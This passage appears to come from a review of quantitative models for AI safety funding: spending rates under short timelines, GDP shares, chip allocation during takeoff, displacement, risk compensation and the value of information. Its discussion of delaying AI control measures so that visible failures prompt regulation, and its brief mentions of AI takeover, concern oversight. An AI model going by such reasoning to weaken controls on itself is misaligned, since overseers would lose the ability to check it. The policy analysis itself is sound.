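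More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the wider movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. His fortune also accounts for most of the 20% growth rate they started from. Excluding his fortune, the movement's money had grown by about 6% a year since 2015. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in their model, but it stays above the 3% that funders were spending.

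Shorter timelines, by contrast, are a strong reason to spend faster. The earliest median in the table, 2030, was eight years away in 2022 and is now about four years away. A funder that spends 5% of its remaining capital each year still has 81% of its starting capital after four years, even with no investment returns, and in this model that money is worthless once AGI arrives. The best rate today is therefore probably above the 25–35% in the table's 2030 column. The exception is a funder that thinks no affordable effort could make an early arrival safe, as in the 17-unit example.

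The prospect of new donors is another reason for existing donors to spend sooner. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder's wealth grows only in proportion to what it already has, but much of the next wave of money may come from people who have just sold shares in AI companies. Suppose that in the two-period example *p* is 50%, research keeps its value, and other donors will spend $200 million in the second period whatever happens. The original funder should then spend its whole $100 million now, rather than the $67 million it should spend without them.

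A common worry about this gap is that some opportunities expire. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because elections and government decisions will have passed. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *contra macaskill on saving money for the intelligence*, thinks the best option is often to spend now on whatever will let donors give more, and faster, at the crucial time. His view is close to Ord's case for growth, but the growth would have only a few years to produce results.

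Large funders have sped up their grantmaking. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has shortened its investigations and approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. By Cook and Corlouer's count, that grant equals about two-thirds of what the organisation gave to reduce AI risk between 2015 and 2022.

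### What leftover money is worth

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, modelled a similar funder and found much lower rates. With a median arrival date around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards.

The models differ mainly in how they value money left over when AI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it has no value. In Dickens's model, the funder can spend it on other good things if the AI is friendly, and the value of the leftover money is the logarithm of the amount. Measured in millions, $1,000 million is worth 6.9 and $500 million is worth 6.2, so spending half reduces the value by only a tenth, while spending 99% reduces it by two-thirds. The funder therefore always keeps a reserve. In an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value, Dickens found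 that the funder spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions spent everything.

For money meant only to make AI safe, Cook and Corlouer's assumption fits better, because a world with friendly superintelligence would probably have little need of it. A foundation with other causes has more reason to keep a reserve. Dickens has since changed the assumption for his own giving. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he treats money as worthless after AI arrives and tries to give equal amounts each year until then. If AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, he would spread half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the total a year for the first five years and 5% a year after that. With a median of seven years and a wide spread of dates, he would start at about 20% a year. If arrival in two, four or eight years were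 equally likely, he would start at 29%.

This rule assumes that even spending is best and leaves out investment returns. One reader considered the omission of returns important and thought funds specialising in AI might return 50–100% a year. Dickens, who usually assumes 5%, replied that a few excellent years are a poor guide to the future. In the two-period example with *p* at 50%, the funder should spend $76 million now if investments return 5% a year, but only about $35 million if they return 50%.

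### A share of national income

These models divide a given sum over time but do not address how large that sum should be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the common argument that generous spending is justified because preparing too little for AI would be far worse than preparing too much. It adds that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify spending almost any amount.

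Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to find a limit with the methods that governments use for road safety. His earlier model asked when to stop developing AI, while this one takes development as given. People give up a share *s* of their income to reduce a single risk of extinction, which they face about ten years from now. At the best level of spending,

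$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta\times\delta\times V$$

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right side is 1.8%.

In the full model, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a year's entire GDP would remove half of that half. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones changed one input at a time:

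| Change | Share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Across 10 million simulations with random inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

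These shares are much too high for the assumptions behind them. If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, or less than 1.2 years of GDP per head. In the baseline, each person spends about $136,000, or nearly 1.6 years of GDP per head, to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $33,000. The formula is wrong because it compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

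When all ten years of cost are included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and it becomes positive only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. It reaches 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Most of the simulations would also give zero, since none has a risk above 2%. The median estimates of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers could still justify very large spending, but the cautious estimate of 1% cannot.

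In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said that the right amount was far above current spending. The claim that spending should be far higher is easier to defend than the 1% figure. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion of safety research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, $100 billion achieves a little over a third of that reduction. But the curve assumes that the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the thousandth billion. If the best projects still lack money and would be funded first, the first $100 billion could easily lower the risk enough to pay for itself.

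### Computing power inside a company

Developers spend computing power as well as money on safety research. In the takeoff scenario that Gan uses throughout, a developer puts 50% of its chips into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. A regulator who wants more chips used for safety can take them from serving customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays everything that follows.

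Moving one percentage point of chips from capability research to safety delays the end of takeoff by 0.11 months. Safety researchers have longer to work before each dangerous level, so the hazard falls by 25% more than if the chips came from customers. But customers also wait longer for the finished AI, and for the chips that research no longer needs once takeoff is over. The cheaper source therefore depends on how many chips customers could use at that point:

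| Share of chips customers can use after takeoff | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, chips from customers | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, chips from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources of chips are equally good at 63.5%. Above that, the chips should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

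The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If capability research starts with 65% of the chips instead of 50%, losing one point slows it less and the threshold rises to 97%. Research should then contribute even if customers could use every freed chip. Anthropic's accounts suggest that this case is realistic. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for research, internal use and free users. In 2025 that share was at least 62%, just below the level at which this conclusion begins to hold. The threshold also rises with the amount of service that the regulator is willing to sacrifice, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more.

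The timing of safety research also matters. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8%, with all the extra chips coming from customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A schedule that starts with more than a third of the chips and returns to 5% halfway up the capability scale cuts it to 51%, with the same total loss to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less from giving up chips early because weaker AI is less useful to them. The case for spending early assumes that what researchers learn from weak models still works on strong ones, which Ord's nearsightedness calls into question. It could also fail if safety research became more than about three times as productive during takeoff.

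Gan then asked how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. For the same loss to customers, the best fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice whenever safety work did not also improve capabilities. This held whether or not safety research was productive, because the same split stayed close to the best. When safety work did improve capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points. These spillovers speed up progress and so reduce customers' losses, so an informed regulator could have assigned many more chips to safety for the same loss.

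Learning about spillovers is therefore more useful than learning about productivity, but only for deciding how to divide chips within a fixed limit on lost service. Productivity still determines how much danger remains. When Gan combined weak productivity with spillovers and with knowledge that carries over poorly to stronger models, the best fixed rule left a 98% chance of catastrophe. Productivity also matters for setting the limit, since a regulator would be unlikely to ask customers to give up much service for research that achieves nothing.

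### How productive safety research is

Every model in this section assumes a figure or a formula for what safety research achieves, and none of these is based on measurement. Tan's race model makes a similar assumption.

| Model | What safety research achieves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Each doubling of total work adds equally to the chance of success | Assumption about problems of unknown difficulty |
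| Cook and Corlouer | Doubling spending yields 23% more new research | Guess, with a range of 7–52% |
| Jones | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | Assumption, varied from 0 to 99% |
| Gan | A month's research removes 8.3% of later hazard | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Tan | Longer research makes AI safer, with diminishing returns | Assumption |

The figures are also very inconsistent. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes a quarter of the risk. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research on 5% of one developer's chips removes almost two-thirds of the later hazard. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, 5% for a year would cost roughly $1.1 billion. Even if salaries and other companies' work made that research fifteen times as expensive, a dollar would still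 achieve thousands of times more in Gan's model than in Jones's.

The limited data available describe effort, not results. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing power, based on staff's best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. Gan suggests measuring how quickly particular safety work lowers the hazard that assessors assign to a system. An evaluator inside a company could estimate the hazard before and after the company adopts a new method, and again when a stronger model replaces the old one. The last estimate would show how much of the protection carries over to the new model. Gan's and Ord's arguments about timing both depend on this. The estimates would still be expert judgements, but judgements about one method on one system are much easier to check than a guess about the whole field.

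## Which research to fund

A funder that has decided how much to spend this year still has to choose between grants. The best choice is the one whose next dollar lowers the risk most, and that amount is a product of three numbers:

$$V = \frac{d\theta}{dx}\times\left(-\frac{dP}{d\theta}\right)\times(1-d)$$

Here *x* is money, *P* is the probability of catastrophe, and θ is the quantity the grant is meant to change, such as the stock of safety knowledge or the time rivals need to notice a broken agreement. Displacement, *d*, is the share of the effect that disappears because others spend less.

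Formal models can estimate how much additional safety knowledge reduces risk. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, for example, raising safety knowledge by 0.01 from the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 1%, which reduces the 75% chance of catastrophe by 0.35 percentage points. But the models don't show how much knowledge $10 million buys, which a funder could learn only from the results of past grants. How much other funding a grant displaces depends on how companies and other donors set their budgets.

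Suppose $10 million of work on making current AI systems more reliable would raise safety knowledge by 0.01, and the same sum spent on methods for verifying limits on AI research would have a 1% chance of making a shared speed rule possible. In Gan's model, a rule that delays takeoff by up to a year cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, so the verification grant would reduce risk by an expected 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for the reliability grant. If displacement is 80% for the reliability work and 10% for verification, the reductions become 0.25 points for verification and 0.07 for reliability. Only the effects on risk come from a model. The other numbers are invented, and which grant is better depends on them.

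### Work that companies would pay for anyway

A hypothetical example shows how large the displacement described in *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* could be. Suppose a company with a research budget of $1 billion earns the most by spending 10% of it on safety. A charity then pays for $10 million of safety work that the company would have bought itself. This has the same effect on the company as adding $10 million to its budget. If the company keeps the same proportions, the result is $1 million more safety work and $9 million more capability work, so displacement is 90%.

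Displacement is much lower for work with little commercial use. If a fifth of the charity's project were useful to the company, the company would treat it as a gift of $2 million and cut its own safety spending by $1.8 million. Total safety spending would rise by $8.2 million.

The post's author allows that safety staff inside companies may still be useful. People who care about catastrophic risk may do better work than people who only want good scores on visible safety measures, and some companies may spend more than their commercial interest requires. The author also doesn't think displacement has misdirected much money so far, because companies had little commercial reason to work on the most serious risks until recently. The author thinks companies' incentives to do this work have been much stronger since the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. If so, a funder can't rely on old evidence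 that a kind of work was neglected.

Displacement also affects policy work, since technology companies can respond to advocacy by lobbying harder. The author replies that extra lobbying costs them money and has diminishing returns, and that the public distrusts them. A prepared advocacy group could also have a lot of influence after a serious incident. These expectations are reasonable, but the 10% displacement assumed for verification above could be far too low for advocacy, where the other side has more money.

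### Fewer accidents, less alarm

The same post describes another way safety work could cancel itself out. Visible AI failures alarm companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. As that effort prevents failures, the alarm fades and the effort falls. Research that prevents small failures might therefore also prevent the increase in safety effort they would have prompted.

The author even argues that companies should perhaps not install control measures while AI is still too weak to take over, because the measures might prevent the warning signs that would bring about a treaty. But the author is unsure how long installation takes or when it should begin, which makes waiting dangerous. Moreover, in Tan's race model, an accident slows nobody down unless it leads to new rules. A funder can prepare such rules and explain past incidents to officials without leaving any system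 less protected.

### Safer systems and bolder developers

Developers may also take more risk when safety methods improve. *Notes on risk compensation* gives training on human ratings as a possible example. This training made language models more reliable and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

The post's simple model has one developer, which takes the amount of safety work *S* as given and chooses capability *C*. The chance of survival is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), and the developer's benefit from surviving is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It maximises

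$$e^{-C/S}(C+k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad C=S-k$$

or *C* = 0 if *S* is below *k*. At *k* = 0, capability rises in proportion to safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much anyone spends. At *k* = 1, safety work makes things worse, unless something else limits capability:

| Safety work | Chance of survival, no limit on capability | Chance of survival, capability at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
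| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 42% | 88% |

One commenter objected that developers show little restraint now. If they already build the most capable systems they can, they are in the lower rows of the right-hand column, where more safety work helps. The post's author largely agreed about the present but thought restraint could become common once AI offers great benefits and poses large risks. Safety research would then work best alongside a limit on capability. The commenter also pointed out that much technical work helps people agree on how dangerous AI is, which can make developers more cautious.

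### What a measurement is worth

Some grants pay for information instead of protection. The value of information is how much a funder expects its decision to improve if it measures an unknown first.

Suppose a funder with $100 million must choose between two portfolios. The rapid portfolio pays for methods that developers could adopt within months and for governments' emergency plans. The patient portfolio trains researchers and builds support for a treaty. The table gives invented values for how many percentage points of risk each would remove:

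| Portfolio | AI progress soon becomes self-sustaining | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Patient | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the funder thinks self-sustaining acceleration has a 40% chance of happening, the rapid portfolio is worth 0.42 points on average and the patient one 0.46. Without more information, the funder should choose the patient portfolio.

A perfect measurement would let the funder choose the right portfolio every time, for an average of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66 points. But the study would use up part of the budget. If the benefit is proportional to the money left over, the funder breaks even with 0.46/0.66 ≈ 70% of the budget left, so it should pay at most about $30 million for the study.

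A study of *r*, the returns to research, would be less reliable, because acceleration also depends on how much more research each better model makes possible. Suppose that the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. The funder follows the result and expects to remove

$$0.32\times0.6+0.12\times0.3+0.08\times0.1+0.48\times0.7=0.572$$

points of risk. The four probabilities cover a correct prediction of acceleration, a false alarm, a missed acceleration and a correct all-clear.

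| Study gives the right answer | Average risk removed | Most the funder should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.48 points | $5 million |
| 80% of the time | 0.57 points | $20 million |
| Always | 0.66 points | $30 million |

These prices assume that the funder is unsure whether acceleration will happen. An 80% reliable study would be worthless to a funder that put the chance of acceleration below 17% or above 76%, because the funder would choose the same portfolio whatever the result. The study would also be worth less to a funder that could split its money between portfolios and faced diminishing returns in each, since splitting the money already limits the loss from a wrong guess.

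However, a published result can improve many funders' decisions. If ten funders faced the choice above, the 80% study would be worth up to $200 million to them together. The result must arrive before they decide, so a rough answer in two months may be worth more than a precise one in two years.

### Cheap surveys and expensive experiments

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could feasibly share and that would help estimate the feedback loop. The table gives some of their requests.

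| Unknown | Evidence so far | Useful new data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Uncertain figures for models since 2024 | Computing power used to train each new model |
| Growth of human research effort | Total headcount | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Spending on running AI researchers | Almost none | Yearly spending by research area |
| Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips | Inconclusive statistics | Randomised experiments, or a survey of managers |
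| Research gained from a more capable model | Staff estimates of their own speed | A randomised trial of the extra capability |
| Whether efficiency gains depend on scale | Evidence that they do | Efficiency measured at several scales |

The survey of managers is probably the cheapest project. It would ask how much faster a team would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If managers expected almost no speedup from extra researchers alone, that would suggest a severe shortage of computing power.

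The survey would be worse at detecting a moderate shortage. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight. Doubling the researchers raises output by 41% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and by 33% if it is 0.5. Few managers could reliably tell these gains apart. Yet a thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply output by 32 if the elasticity is 1 and by only 2 if it is 0.5. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would help somewhat, since output would then be multiplied by 3.2 or 1.8.

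Experiments that randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get would be more reliable but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by using AI workers instead of people. This would also be closer to the situation that matters, in which AI does most of the research.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would think a software-driven explosion less likely, because more AI researchers would not automatically bring more good data. An experiment could change the data while keeping the algorithm the same, which existing studies can't do because they analyse published models. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few organisations have enough chips to run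 that test at the frontier, so a charity would probably need a developer's cooperation.

One reader doubted that these experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research and suggested studying what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning on the job. That would help forecast when full automation might arrive, but it would not show whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A funder choosing between the rapid and patient portfolios would therefore still need the experiments.

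### What each kind of model favours

The growth models support spending on measurement more clearly than on any particular policy. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments monitor automation inside companies, develop ways to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They also want companies to report incidents involving internal AI systems and disclose how they decide to use those systems more widely. These proposals rest partly on concerns about human oversight, which the growth models do not include. Forethought similarly recommends watching for early signs of acceleration and putting technical safeguards in place before AI research is automated.

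Race models support rules and verification more directly, but they assume that somebody can monitor or enforce the rules. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), an evolutionary study of rewards and penalties, warns that national sovereignty could make monitoring and enforcement difficult or impossible. That is a reason to fund research on verifying limits without full access to a rival's systems.

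| Kind of model | Work it favours | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Growth models | Measuring automation and the returns to research | Firmly, since small differences in these numbers change the outcome |
| Takeoff simulations | Work that can be ready within a few years | Moderately, since the forecast dates keep moving |
| Hazard models | Measuring what safety research achieves | Firmly for measurement, weakly for the best date to pause |
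| One-shot races | Sharing the winner's profits and reducing hostility between rivals | Moderately on direction, weakly on size |
| Races over time | Fast verification and shared rules on speed | Moderately, if rivals can see and answer each other's moves |
| Evolutionary models | Enforceable pledges and rewards for safe developers | Weakly for disasters that leave nobody to learn from them |

### How funders have used models

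Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote Cotra's 2020 report on timelines and Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds. The existence of these reports doesn't show that they changed any particular grant decision.

Open Philanthropy has also defended "giving to learn", which means making some grants partly to discover what opportunities exist. This is a value-of-information argument, but it doesn't include a calculation. Another of the funder's principles makes that calculation harder, because it expects a few enormous successes to account for much of its impact and to make up for many failures. If only one grant in a hundred succeeds on that scale, a sample of 20 past grants has an 82% chance of containing no such success. The sample's average result would then be a poor guide to what the next grant will achieve.

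The Future of Life Institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) lists its grant for Han's evolutionary race models as $224,747. According to Teesside University, which led the project, the work ran from November 2018 to July 2021, and its publications include the study of races on networks. A grant this small would pay for itself if the work made a $100 million budget just over 0.2% more effective. But the grant is an example of a funder paying for models, which is easier to document than a funder acting on their results.

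Research priorities still depend largely on judgement. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before a meeting in February 2026, and 43 of them wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), that work scored +0.78, while work on AI that takes over by itself scored −0.14. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy and policy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options.

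Respondents who expected artificial general intelligence by 2032 tended to favour more resources for preventing AI takeover, while those who expected it later tended to favour fewer. Better evidence on timing might therefore change some priorities, though people who worry most about takeover may also be more inclined to believe in early dates.

The survey has weaknesses as a guide for funders. One critic thought the meeting had mostly invited people from one school of thought, and that its reading list had promoted concern about people seizing power. The organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the material. The critic also noted that the question about resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every field to grow, while others may have been dividing a fixed budget. The survey predates the Hugging Face incident and the latest evidence of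 acceleration, so the same people might answer differently now.

Essays written for the meeting broadly agreed that the field was held back by a lack of talent, not a lack of money. If that is right, extra money buys less research than the average cost of research suggests, because new projects would compete for the same people. A funder should then use a lower value for *dθ/dx* in its calculation, or pay to bring experienced people into the field.

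### A calculator with the wrong probability

Multiplying guesses can produce an answer that looks more precise than it is. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) tried to calculate the value of one new safety researcher. The inputs included a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, a 5% fall in that risk each time total research effort doubles, and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would take the job. Hazem calculated that the researcher would do as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

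Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. In May, a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Hazem did not know where the wrong figure had come from and had probably failed to check it while using Claude to find sources. A forecast of AI's arrival attributed to the same group in January 2026 did not exist. Hazem warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

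Since the estimate is roughly proportional to the risk, correcting that one input would raise the estimate from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. The member of Samotsvety thought this strengthened the case for safety work and that the original figure could still serve as a cautious estimate. But the other inputs are also uncertain. If six multiplied inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 15 (3^√6). With an estimate of $5.1 million, the true value could then be anywhere from $350,000 to $75 million.

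The calculation also assumes that safety research always reduces risk. Yudkowsky commented that the hard part is making sure the effect is positive. Dickens thought much past research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. If an average researcher has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit is 40% of the calculator's figure. At even odds, it is zero.

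A funder choosing between two safety grants can avoid some of these errors, because the number of lives at stake affects both grants equally and cancels out of the comparison. The overall chance of catastrophe also cancels out if each grant's effect is estimated as a percentage reduction in that chance. The comparison then depends on how much each grant would achieve, how much of that others would have done anyway, and whether the work could do harm. These estimates are also uncertain, but the funder can check them against the results of earlier grants.
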